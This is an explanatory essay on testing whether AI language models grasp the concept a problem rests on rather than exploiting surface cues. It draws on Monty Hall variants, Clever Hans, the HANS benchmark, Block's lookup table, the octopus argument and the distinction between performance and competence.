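# Testing whether an AI system has the concept a problem depends on

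## The concept a problem rests on

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share that each model gets right.

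The share of questions an AI system answers correctly is easier to compute than to interpret. Some questions depend on a single concept, and a person who lacks it will usually get them wrong. A language model that lacks it may still answer correctly, because the question resembles many texts in its training data where that answer followed. A correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the concept or relied on the resemblance.

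### The Monty Hall problem

A problem's load-bearing concept is the concept that every method needs in order to give right answers across a family of related problems. The definition requires a family because luck or memory can be enough to solve a single problem. The term is a working label that sets aside philosophical accounts of what a concept is.

The Monty Hall problem is a well-known example. In the usual version, given in *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?* (2024), a game show contestant faces three closed doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the others. The contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to reveal a goat, then offers to let the contestant switch to the other closed door. Should the contestant switch?

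Bayes' rule gives the answer. The probability of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the contestant picks door 1, and let E be the event that the host opens door 3 to show a goat. Let C1, C2 and C3 be the events that the car is behind door 1, 2 or 3. Each has a probability of 1/3 at the start.

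Take first a host who always reveals a goat, and who chooses between doors 2 and 3 at random when both hide one.

- If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 half the time: P(E | C1) = 1/2.
- If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3: P(E | C2) = 1.
- If it is behind door 3, he never opens it: P(E | C3) = 0.

So P(E) = 1/3 × (1/2 + 1 + 0) = 1/2, and P(C2 | E) = (1/3 × 1) ÷ 1/2 = 2/3, which means a player who swaps wins two times in three.

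In another version, the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally opens one of the other doors, which happens to have a goat behind it. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) credits this version to Rosenthal, who called it "Monty Fall". If the car is behind door 2, the host now opens door 3 only half the time, so P(E | C2) drops from 1 to 1/2. The other conditional probabilities stay the same. P(E) becomes 1/3 × (1/2 + 1/2 + 0) = 1/3, and P(C2 | E) = (1/3 × 1/2) ÷ 1/3 = 1/2, so swapping makes no difference.

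Counting games may make this easier to believe. In 300 games, the first pick is right about 100 times and wrong about 200. If the host avoids the car, swapping wins all 200 games in which the first pick was wrong. If the host stumbles, he reveals the car in about 100 of those 200 games, which don't count because the contestant in the puzzle has seen a goat. That leaves about 100 games in which swapping wins and 100 in which it loses.

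In both versions, the contestant sees a goat behind an open door and is offered a swap. The chance of winning by swapping is 2/3 in one version and 1/2 in the other because the evidence was selected differently. How evidence is selected is therefore the concept the problem depends on, and it applies to other hosts too. *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?* raises the possibility of a host who opens a door and offers a swap only when the first guess was right. Swapping always loses against that host.

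| Version | P(E \| C1) | P(E \| C2) | P(E \| C3) | Chance that swapping wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host knows, always reveals a goat | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Same host, new names and colours | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Host opens a door at random, a goat appears | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Host offers a swap only after a right first guess | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the host is called Amara, the doors are red, green and blue, and llamas replace the goats. The answer is still 2/3, because Amara still knows where the car is and always shows a llama. The accident with the banana peel takes up only a few words in an otherwise familiar story, but it changes the answer. Someone who has the concept will change their answer because of the accident, but not because of the new name, colors or animals.

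### Other ways to a right answer

The doors, the goat and the game-show host are surface cues, which are features of wording, format or topic that often go with the right answer but do not make it right. A shortcut is a rule that uses such cues, for example "Three doors and a goat, so swap." It works on the usual test items, sometimes perfectly, but fails when the cues lead to a different answer than the concept does. This definition follows a line of work by Geirhos and colleagues, which *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies to language models.

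Shortcuts are harder to notice when a model is fluent, meaning that it can produce well-formed, on-topic, expert-sounding text whether or not it grasps the concept. A fluent model can surround the answer "swap" with a correct-looking paragraph about conditional probability because there are thousands of such paragraphs to imitate.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list the usual routes: benchmark files scraped along with the rest of the web, blog posts and teaching notes that reproduce the problems, question-and-answer collections used in later training, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. They ran web searches for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and flagged 13.8% because the results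 contained much of the question's wording along with the correct answer. Such a match proves only that the question was on the web, and the search could have missed paraphrased copies. A search is hardly necessary for the Monty Hall problem, because Steve Selvin published it in 1975 and many explanations of it have appeared since.

### The horse that read its questioner

Psychologists met this difficulty long before computers. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans across Germany. Hans tapped his hoof to answer sums, calendar questions and musical puzzles. Von Osten sincerely believed in Hans's abilities, and a commission that investigated in 1904 correctly found no trickery.

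The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer, as he describes in *Clever Hans*. Hans got 90 to 100% right, depending on the series, when the questioner knew it, and at most 10% when the questioner did not. Pfungst also fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in 2 of the 35 in which he could not. The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it once the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could get any count he liked by making the movement on purpose.

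In an earlier round of trials, the blinders von Osten supplied were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had seen around them. Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans did not need to see. When a control only partly removes a cue, reliance on that cue can be mistaken for knowledge.

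The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell still uses the horse as a cautionary tale for people who assess AI, most recently in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

### HANS: a test built around three shortcuts

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gave the first clean demonstration in language models. It studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The best systems scored well on the test questions of the standard benchmark, MNLI, which had 392,702 training pairs. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the systems were looking for words shared by the two sentences. They wrote down three rules that such a system might follow and built a test set, HANS, which shares its name with the horse Clever Hans. Each rule gives the right answer on half the pairs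 in HANS and the wrong answer on the other half.

| Rule | What the rule assumes | A pair on which it fails | BERT where the rule works | BERT where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise implies any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | A premise implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
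| Constituent | A premise implies every complete phrase in its grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

Thirty sentence templates produced 1,000 pairs each. BERT, the strongest of the four systems trained on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test and got the HANS scores shown above. Random guessing would score 50% in every cell. The other three systems had quite different designs but failed in much the same way.

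The sentences may have been hard, since people recruited online got only 76% right, although three linguists got 97%. The three rules probably did not cause the online group's errors, because that group did about equally well when the hypothesis follows (75%) and when it does not (77%).

BERT may have been able to handle word order even though its score collapsed on HANS. Other research had found that the same model could tell subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% when McCoy and colleagues swapped the two. They attribute the failure mostly to the training data. Among the MNLI pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, 2,158 fit the overlap rule and 261 contradict it. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, BERT's score on every part of HANS rose to 100%.

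The extra training data seems to have replaced one of BERT's shortcuts with another. When the team repeated the training with some sentence types held back, BERT did well on several of the missing types. But it scored 0% on passive sentences where the hypothesis does follow, plausibly because the only passives left in the extra data were ones where it does not follow.

HANS is now a historical test, but models trained the same way still show the behaviour it exposed. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training still scores 1 to 10% on the pairs where the three rules fail. The strongest correction method that left its other scores intact reached 55% for lexical overlap, 35% for constituents and 19% for subsequences. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the baseline models labelled 94.7% of HANS items "implied", though only half are.

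Larger general-purpose models do better, but unevenly. In tests by Yuan and colleagues with no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 100% of the failing lexical-overlap pairs right, along with 73.5% of the subsequence pairs and 80% of the constituent pairs. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 got 42%, 6% and under 1%. Results also depend a good deal on the prompt. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored below 50% on the failing pairs for both subsequences and constituents.

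Worked examples in the prompt can raise or lower scores. When Yuan and colleagues gave the largest Llama 2 model three examples from MNLI, its scores on the failing pairs fell from between 35 and 54% to below 4%. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested the later Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, whose overall HANS accuracy was poor without examples and rose sharply with a few. The two studies used different models, but they also took their examples from different sources. Madaan and colleagues drew theirs from HANS, the benchmark under test, which includes pairs that break the rules. Such pairs are rare in MNLI. Madaan and colleagues also found almost no HANS text in the training data they checked, so contamination is unlikely to explain the gains for the models they examined. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers seldom report inference tests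 for newer ones, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

### Why a right answer leaves the question open

More recent models have a similar problem. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested models from eight providers, each with and without written reasoning, on classic probability paradoxes and on disguised versions with the same structure. Accuracy was almost perfect on the classic paradoxes, except Simpson's paradox. It fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions, where the models without written reasoning did worst. Some of the stronger models still named the original puzzle, so the disguise, like von Osten's small blinders, let some of the cue through. The models may therefore depend on familiar wording more than the measured drop suggests.

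One of the study's problems reverses the Monty Hall answer. Three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep, which the contestant wants and can recognise but the host cannot. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens one of the others at random from those that hide a sheep. It reveals the ordinary sheep. This was certain to happen if the contestant had picked the golden sheep, had a probability of 1/2 if the contestant had picked the car, and was impossible if the contestant had picked the ordinary sheep. Bayes' rule therefore gives a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2) = 2/3 that the golden sheep is behind the door already picked, so the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch", but others did not make this mistake. Across the study's 20 counterintuitive problems, the best configuration, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, averaged 84%. It would be hasty to conclude that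 models in general either have or lack these concepts.

Bayes' rule applies to the test result itself. Let one hypothesis be that the model has the concept, and the other that it follows a shortcut:

odds after a right answer = odds before × P(right | concept) ÷ P(right | shortcut)

On the HANS sentence pairs where word overlap gives the correct label, a system would almost always answer correctly whether it had the concept or used the shortcut, so right answers barely change the odds that it has the concept. On the pairs where overlap misleads, the shortcut almost never produces a right answer, so even a few right answers are strong evidence for the concept. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the system lacks the concept, since attentive people missed about a quarter of the HANS items.

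In the Monty Hall problem, how much the opened door tells you depends on how the host chose it. Similarly, how much a benchmark score tells you about a model depends on how the problems were chosen. On familiar problems, a shortcut and the concept lead to the same answer. A model could write "Swap, with probability 2/3" because it understood the host's role or because it had memorized the answer to a famous puzzle. Asking about a host who slips and opens a door by accident is a better test, but not a decisive one, because this variant, known as Monty Fall, has been in print for years and its answer may also be in the training data.

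## What it takes to have a concept

Testing whether a model has a concept requires deciding what counts as having it. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about this, and the disagreement affects the results. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a framework in which the same machine can have understanding if the criterion is ability and lack it if the criterion is good internal models. Two people could therefore agree on all of a model's test scores and still disagree about whether it understands anything.

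The concept behind the Monty Hall problem is that the value of a piece of evidence depends on how it was selected. Below is how a tester would test for this concept under each of four accounts of what it takes to have one.

| What having the concept consists in | A test this would justify |
|---|---|
| Ability: sorting, inferring and acting correctly with it | Describe many different hosts and check the answer for each |
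| Recombination: being able to combine it with the other concepts one has | Ask about a friend who mentions only the bets he won |
| Reference: connecting the words to the things they stand for | Have the system play for a real prize behind real doors |
| Inner organisation: having an internal state that unites the different cases and drives the answers | Find a state that tracks whether the host knew, change it, and see whether the answer changes |

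### Block's lookup table

The simplest view is that having a concept means being able to use it. On this view, if someone can tell a Monty Hall host who knows where the prize is from one who reveals a losing door by luck, draws the right conclusions and bets accordingly, they have the concept, and no further test is needed. This view is attractive for AI because it doesn't require a machine to work the way a brain does.

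In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever one is asked. He tried to show that no amount of correct behaviour is enough to make a system intelligent, and the same argument applies to whether a system has a particular concept.

1. English has a finite number of words, and a person can type only so many of them in an hour. The number of conversations that fit into an hour is therefore finite, though enormous.
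2. In some of these conversations, everything that one of the parties contributes is sensible. A very large team of programmers could in principle list them all.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the questioner replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on.
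4. This machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the questioner types in that hour.
5. But all it does is match strings and print them. The programmers did all the thinking, before the conversation started. In Block's view it has the intelligence of a toaster.
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. How the replies come about matters too.

Imagine a machine that looks up its answers in a list programmers prepared in advance, which covers every trap a tester could type within an hour. If the tester asks for the chance of winning the Monty Hall problem by switching doors, the machine prints 2/3. If the tester adds that the host slipped on a banana peel and revealed a goat by accident, it prints 1/2, because a programmer worked out that case years ago.

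The argument depends mostly on step 5, which Block supports with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. He looks like a genius until you learn how he does it. So we seem to treat good play as evidence of a player's intelligence, but stop crediting the player when we learn that someone else did the thinking. Block claims only that some methods disqualify a system from counting as intelligent, and that looking up stored replies is one of them. He doesn't require a system to think as humans do. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but process information quite differently, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

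Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows this. He compares the machine to a suitor who recites love poetry that someone else whispers to him. This may be right about the suitor, but it doesn't help a tester much, because the recital sounds the same whoever wrote the lines.

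A more practical objection is that no finite table could cover open-ended variation. Block starts from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. People have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. Block accepts that people could go on forever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died, whereas the table would run out. But he points out that this is a claim about people's inner mechanisms, which are what he said mattered.

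Block seems to win the argument about definitions, but the size of the table matters a great deal for real systems. A language model has billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and could not store anything like 10^1500 conversations. As the range of questions it answers correctly widens, stored answers can explain less of its success.

A system could also do without the concept by using something much smaller than the full table. Block notes that a machine could pass for a person without being perfect, because people misread questions and lose interest. A modest stock of conversations might be enough, along with some tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program picked out the word "father" and printed one of its stock questions about fathers. A language model could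 similarly memorize the famous puzzles and handle the rest by keyword. This is much more plausible than a table larger than the universe, and to rule it out, a test needs problems that can't be solved by memory or keywords.

### Recombining the parts

The entries in Block's table are independent of one another, so you could delete half of them and the rest would work as before. Human thoughts seem to depend on one another, and some philosophers have made this dependence the defining feature of having concepts.

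Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), proposed the generality constraint. Someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. If you can think that the host is careless and the contestant is lucky, you can also think that the host is lucky and the contestant is careless. Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, such as a careless prime number.

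Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar idea, which they called systematicity, in an argument about machines in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Systematicity means that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand others made from the same parts. Any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas a tourist with a phrase book can memorise either sentence without the other. Inference works the same way, since anyone who can infer P from "P and Q" can also infer it from "P and Q and R". Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by proposing that the mind manipulates symbols with parts. They thought that a neural network without such symbols would be systematic only by accident, while one that had them would just be another way of building a symbol system.

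Language models are neural networks, and nothing in their design requires them to form such symbols, but training may produce something similar. Keller and Eisenmann describe research that traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first reached an internal representation of Texas and went from there to Austin. So the 1988 argument doesn't settle what a trained network can do, and researchers have to test it.

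The obvious test of whether a system has a concept is to rearrange the parts of a problem it can solve and see whether it still succeeds. BERT at first failed this test on HANS when the subject and object of a sentence were swapped.

Failing a problem does not necessarily show that a model lacks the concept the problem depends on. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a model that readily accepts that all apples are fruits, given that all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits. The model is less likely to accept an equally valid argument from absurd premises to the conclusion that some apples are institutions. Researchers had found a mechanism inside the model that handled the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms, which respond to how plausible the content is, outweighed it. People are also more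 willing to accept arguments with believable conclusions, and nobody infers from this that they lack the concept "all".

Successful recombination isn't enough either. A few lines of code could turn "John loves the girl" into "the girl loves John" without any concept of love.

### The octopus and the bear

That code seems to lack a link between the word "loves" and anything in the world. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that language models lack the same link, and that no amount of further text could supply it. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay about the dispute, traces it to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. The argument has four premises.

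1. Form is the observable side of language: sounds, marks on paper, characters in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, above all what the speaker is trying to get across.
2. A system that learns only from form sees one side of this relation.
3. Nobody can work out the relation from that side alone, however much of it they see.
4. A language model learns only from form.

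It follows that a language model cannot learn meaning. A story about an octopus supports the third premise. Two English speakers, A and B, are stuck on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An extremely clever octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. He manages small talk, and when A describes a newly invented coconut catapult, vague praise is enough of a reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks what to do. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, and no earlier exchange is close enough to copy, so he can't help.

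Critics have challenged every step of this argument. Against the first premise, one tradition in philosophy holds that much of a word's meaning lies in its connections with other words. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of "bachelor", which nobody grasps without grasping its connection to "man" and "unmarried". Text is full of such connections. A person blind from birth can know that red is closer to orange than to blue, and seems to have a concept of red, though an incomplete one. For the concept behind the Monty Hall problem, the missing part looks small, because people can't see or touch how evidence was selected but have reasoned about it extensively in writing.

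People choose their words partly because of how things are, so text carries information about the world it describes. The second and third premises overlook this connection. Beckmann and Queloz retell a story by the researcher Kenneth Li that illustrates it. A crow sits outside a window, where it can hear two friends calling out their moves in the board game Othello but can't see the board. After many games, the crow starts calling out moves itself, and they are nearly always legal. Seeds on its perch turn out to be laid out like the discs on the board. When someone rearranges some of the seeds, the crow's next call is legal only in the rearranged position. Li and colleagues got this kind of result from Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves.

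So a system can sometimes recover facts about a situation from text. But Othello is a favourable case, because the board has only 64 squares and the list of moves determines exactly what is on each one. A's messages to B leave much about bears undetermined. Bender and Koller could also reply that having a record of which squares are whose falls far short of knowing what a disc is.

The fourth premise was closer to the truth in 2020 than it is now. Many of the most powerful models also process images, audio or video, as Keller and Eisenmann point out, and developers train models further using people's judgements of their answers. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, adds that a model's original training is a poor guide to the finished product, which may run programs or database queries and feed the results back to the model. None of this refutes Bender and Koller,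 whose conclusion is about systems that learn from form alone, but it means their conclusion covers fewer systems.

If a conclusion is supposed to hold for any amount of text, no test score could count against it. But the octopus story does suggest that a system with only text should fail in situations unlike anything in its text. Good advice about bears from a language model proves little, because people have written so much about bears. A better test would use an invented predicament that nobody has described.

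### What a good route might look like

Beckmann and Queloz try to describe what a good route to an answer looks like, which would be useful if Block is right that the route matters. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and sort it into three kinds according to what is connected.

- **Conceptual understanding** connects the different appearances of one thing. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under various descriptions, in several languages and in pictures.
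- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts that happen to be true, such as the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist. It can also follow changes, as Othello-GPT does when a move flips several discs.
- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through a single rule. A small network learned to add on a circular scale, like a clock face on which 9 + 5 makes 2. It first memorised its examples. Later it developed a compact method, equivalent to adding angles around a circle, that also worked for sums it had never seen.

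An internal pattern can correlate with a thing without the system having a concept of it. An expert might read the position of the jet streams off the numbers inside a climate model, but nobody would credit the model with the concept of a jet stream. Beckmann and Queloz therefore draw on a stricter test, which requires the pattern to help cause the system's behaviour towards the thing and help explain why that behaviour succeeds. Claude's pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge meets at least the causal requirement, since Claude claimed to be the bridge when researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum. Having a concept also requires being able to misapply it, and a model that calls itself a bridge has plainly done so. On one view, this counts as a mistake because training selected the pattern to represent the bridge.

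Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models have forms of all three kinds of understanding, but that a model usually runs many mechanisms in parallel, some much better than others. They compare a model to a gigantic committee whose members mostly work alone. To add 36 and 59, one version of Claude combined a mechanism that put the sum at roughly 92 with others that worked out its final digits. In the syllogism about apples, the model had a mechanism that could handle the problem, but other mechanisms outweighed it.

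This is a problem for any account based on inner organisation, because a system may have a mechanism that embodies the concept but make little use of it in producing a given answer. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people rely on rules of thumb too, but they think people differ in being able to override these rules and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. People can do this, but it is unclear how often they do.

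John Wentworth (2025) makes a similar complaint in *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"*, based on using models rather than looking inside them. He starts from a feeling that something is missing and admits that his explanations of it may be wrong. He imagines a bag of photographs, each showing a small patch of a world map. A person with the bag would piece the map together, but he suggests that a language model leaves the photographs separate. It can chain three or four together to answer a question, but it would never look at the whole map and wonder whether the continents had moved. His main evidence is mathematical proofs in which a model gives a symbol one meaning, later uses it with another, and carries on without fixing the error. Someone writing down a single clear picture of the proof would not do that.

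Readers replied that people do it all the time. One of them had played a strategy game for dozens of hours with two rules of thumb about food and industry before noticing that they contradicted each other. Wentworth grants that larger models put together larger consistent pieces, and he isn't sure that people are so different. His impressions are also based on models from 2025. One reader suggested testing these impressions by mixing up the sentences of two proofs that use the same variable names and asking a model to put both proofs back together. Many of the sentences would fit either proof when read alone, so the model would have to keep track of each argument as a whole.

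### All or nothing?

If people's concepts are this patchy, whether an AI system has a concept may not be a yes-or-no question. Another of Wentworth's readers describes a three-year-old who talks very well but can't grasp the difference between a city and a country, however often her parents explain it. Right after a five-hour flight, she asks whether they are near her parent's work, which is normally an hour from home by train. Her five-year-old sibling finds all this obvious. It seems natural to say that the younger child has part of the concept of a city.

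Keller and Eisenmann think that much of the dispute about language models comes from ignoring the possibility that a capacity comes in degrees. If a capacity is all-or-nothing and human performance sets the standard, then any significant gap between people and a model, even on one well-chosen test, proves that the model lacks the capacity. They find this reasoning in a 2023 paper by the psychologist Tomer Ullman on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In a standard test, someone finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that this person expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the standard test but failed to account for this change. Ullman concluded that such models probably don't have theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann object that theory of mind comes in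 degrees and varies among people as well.

Keller and Eisenmann accept that if having a concept were all-or-nothing, failing a test would show that a system lacks it. That seems to concede too much, because the inference also assumes that whoever has a concept always applies it, which people's own mistakes on HANS make doubtful. A system may also fail because it has trouble with a related concept. Keller and Eisenmann cite work by Pi and colleagues, who found that many errors on Ullman's altered tests disappeared once the prompt stated the physical implications, such as that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. Those models had some trouble with transparency, whether or not they understood belief.

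The graded view can also be abused to excuse any failure. A model that answers "chocolate" whenever the label reads "chocolate", no matter what the person can see, is just copying the label, and it would be a stretch to say it has a little of the concept of belief. A partial or unreliable grasp should produce scattered mistakes, so mistakes that keep following the same cue point to a shortcut.

Lin finds all-or-nothing thinking in academic publishers' rules, some of which state that language models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. He would rather ask which tasks a given system can do, how reliably, and under what documented conditions.

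### A working standard

A test for a concept needs a standard that recognizes that a system can have the concept to different degrees, but that rules out shortcuts. From here on, a system has a concept if it uses the concept correctly across a stated range of variations without relying on surface cues.

Having a concept is a matter of degree, because a model can have it over one range of problems but not over a wider one. For example, a model might handle selected evidence in any game show, with any number of doors, but miss it when a company publishes only its successful drug trials. A model or a person can make a few mistakes within a range and still have the concept there, but not if their answers consistently lean towards a cue.

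The condition on how a system reaches its answers excludes Block's table and Weizenbaum's keywords, but not Martians. A tester can check whether a system meets it by writing problems in which the cue and the concept lead to different answers, or by looking inside the system for the mechanism that produces its answers. Questions alone can't establish this with certainty, because Block's imaginary machine would answer them all correctly. But a real model has limited storage, so each new kind of variation it handles makes it less likely that the model memorized its answers.

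This standard does not require a system to have seen a door or a goat. Bender and Koller's question about reference becomes part of the test if the stated range includes opening real doors. If the range includes only written problems, a model can meet the standard while their question remains unanswered.

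## When a score misstates an ability

Having a concept is a general ability that applies across a range of problems, but a tester sees only answers to particular questions. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, which is the general ability the tester wants to learn about. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, trace the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who drew it in 1965. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it claims to measure. When construct validity is low, performance is a poor guide to competence.

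A score can overstate or understate an ability. BERT's high score on MNLI overstated its grasp of inference, as its results on HANS showed. Melanie Mitchell retells a well-known example of the opposite error, from research on babies, in her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy once a cloth covers it, and concluded that they don't know hidden objects still exist. Many later researchers think that babies know this much earlier, but forget about the toy or can't yet coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

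*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to AI. Some systems come close to human accuracy but fail in ways that look strange to people. Such a failure alone doesn't show whether the difference in ability is deep or superficial.

### Demands that hide an ability

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow the term "task demand" from developmental psychology. A task demand is a feature that makes a task harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, turning a sum into a story adds a task demand to an arithmetic test, because the solver must also understand the story. Larger numbers also make the test harder, but they don't add a task demand, because handling numbers is the ability being tested.

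One study tested the same abilities in two ways on 13 openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, the less demanding method checked whether a model gave a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The more demanding method showed the model both sentences, numbered, and asked which was more grammatical. A model could give the right sentence a higher probability and still fail the second test because it did not follow the question.

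Models generally scored higher with less demanding test methods, and the gap tended to be widest in the smallest models. The link between this gap and model size was statistically significant for grammar, analogies and predicting the last word of a passage, but not for a set of trick questions. When Hu and Frank tested one model at ten points during its training, the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier.

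The trick questions show that a less demanding test can also mislead. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, how much is the coat? The right answer is $1.50, since the chair then costs $11.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the less demanding version, a model passed if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. The small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they gave much higher probability to other answers. It would be odd to credit them with resisting the tempting answer when they were unlikely to give it anyway.

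The study tested models from early 2024 or before, which their developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. The gaps are probably smaller in today's assistants, so the study is better evidence that such gaps exist than of their current size.

The idea of a task demand is also easy to abuse, because a tester can call any obstacle "unrelated" after seeing a model fail. Reading an image, for example, is unrelated to abstract reasoning but is part of understanding pictures. So the tester has to state which ability the claim is about before the test, and then check separately whether the suspected obstacle actually hinders the model.

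### What benchmark makers check

Few benchmark makers do all of this. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned something contested, such as harmlessness. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. About 32% compared models with people, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately.

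Some of the problems that Bean and colleagues describe would inflate scores. A benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without a calculator contains numbers that the examiners chose to be easy. Success on it would not predict success with larger numbers, which language models struggle with. Other problems would lower scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a strict layout, such as JSON, a standard machine-readable data format. A model may solve the problem but be marked wrong because of a misplaced bracket. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately and letting the model try again. If a reasoning test depends on factual knowledge, they recommend testing that knowledge first and adjusting the scores.

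### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell thinks AI researchers could learn from people who study babies and animals, since they also have to work out what a very different mind can do. She offers six principles.

1. **Watch for your own anthropomorphic biases.** People readily see human feelings and abilities in anything that looks or talks like them. What looks like a monkey's smile is a sign of terror, and a chatbot's fluency can make an exam for humans seem a suitable test for it.
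2. **Be sceptical of every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls for other strategies.** Several strategies can produce the same behaviour, and a control can separate them.
3. **Invent new variations of the test.** Accuracy on one fixed set of questions doesn't show whether an ability survives changes that wouldn't trouble a person.
4. **Be curious about mechanisms.** How a system gets its answers helps to predict what it will do elsewhere. Many young children can count before they understand that the numbers stand for quantities.
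5. **Consider performance and competence separately.** A system may have an ability that the task prevents it from showing.
6. **Analyse failures and welcome negative results.** The kinds of mistakes a system makes are clues to how it works, and finding that a hypothesis fails can be an important result.

Mitchell says the second is perhaps the most important and that AI researchers largely ignore it. Her example is a long dispute about babies. In a 2007 study, babies watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down. Almost all the babies then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others.

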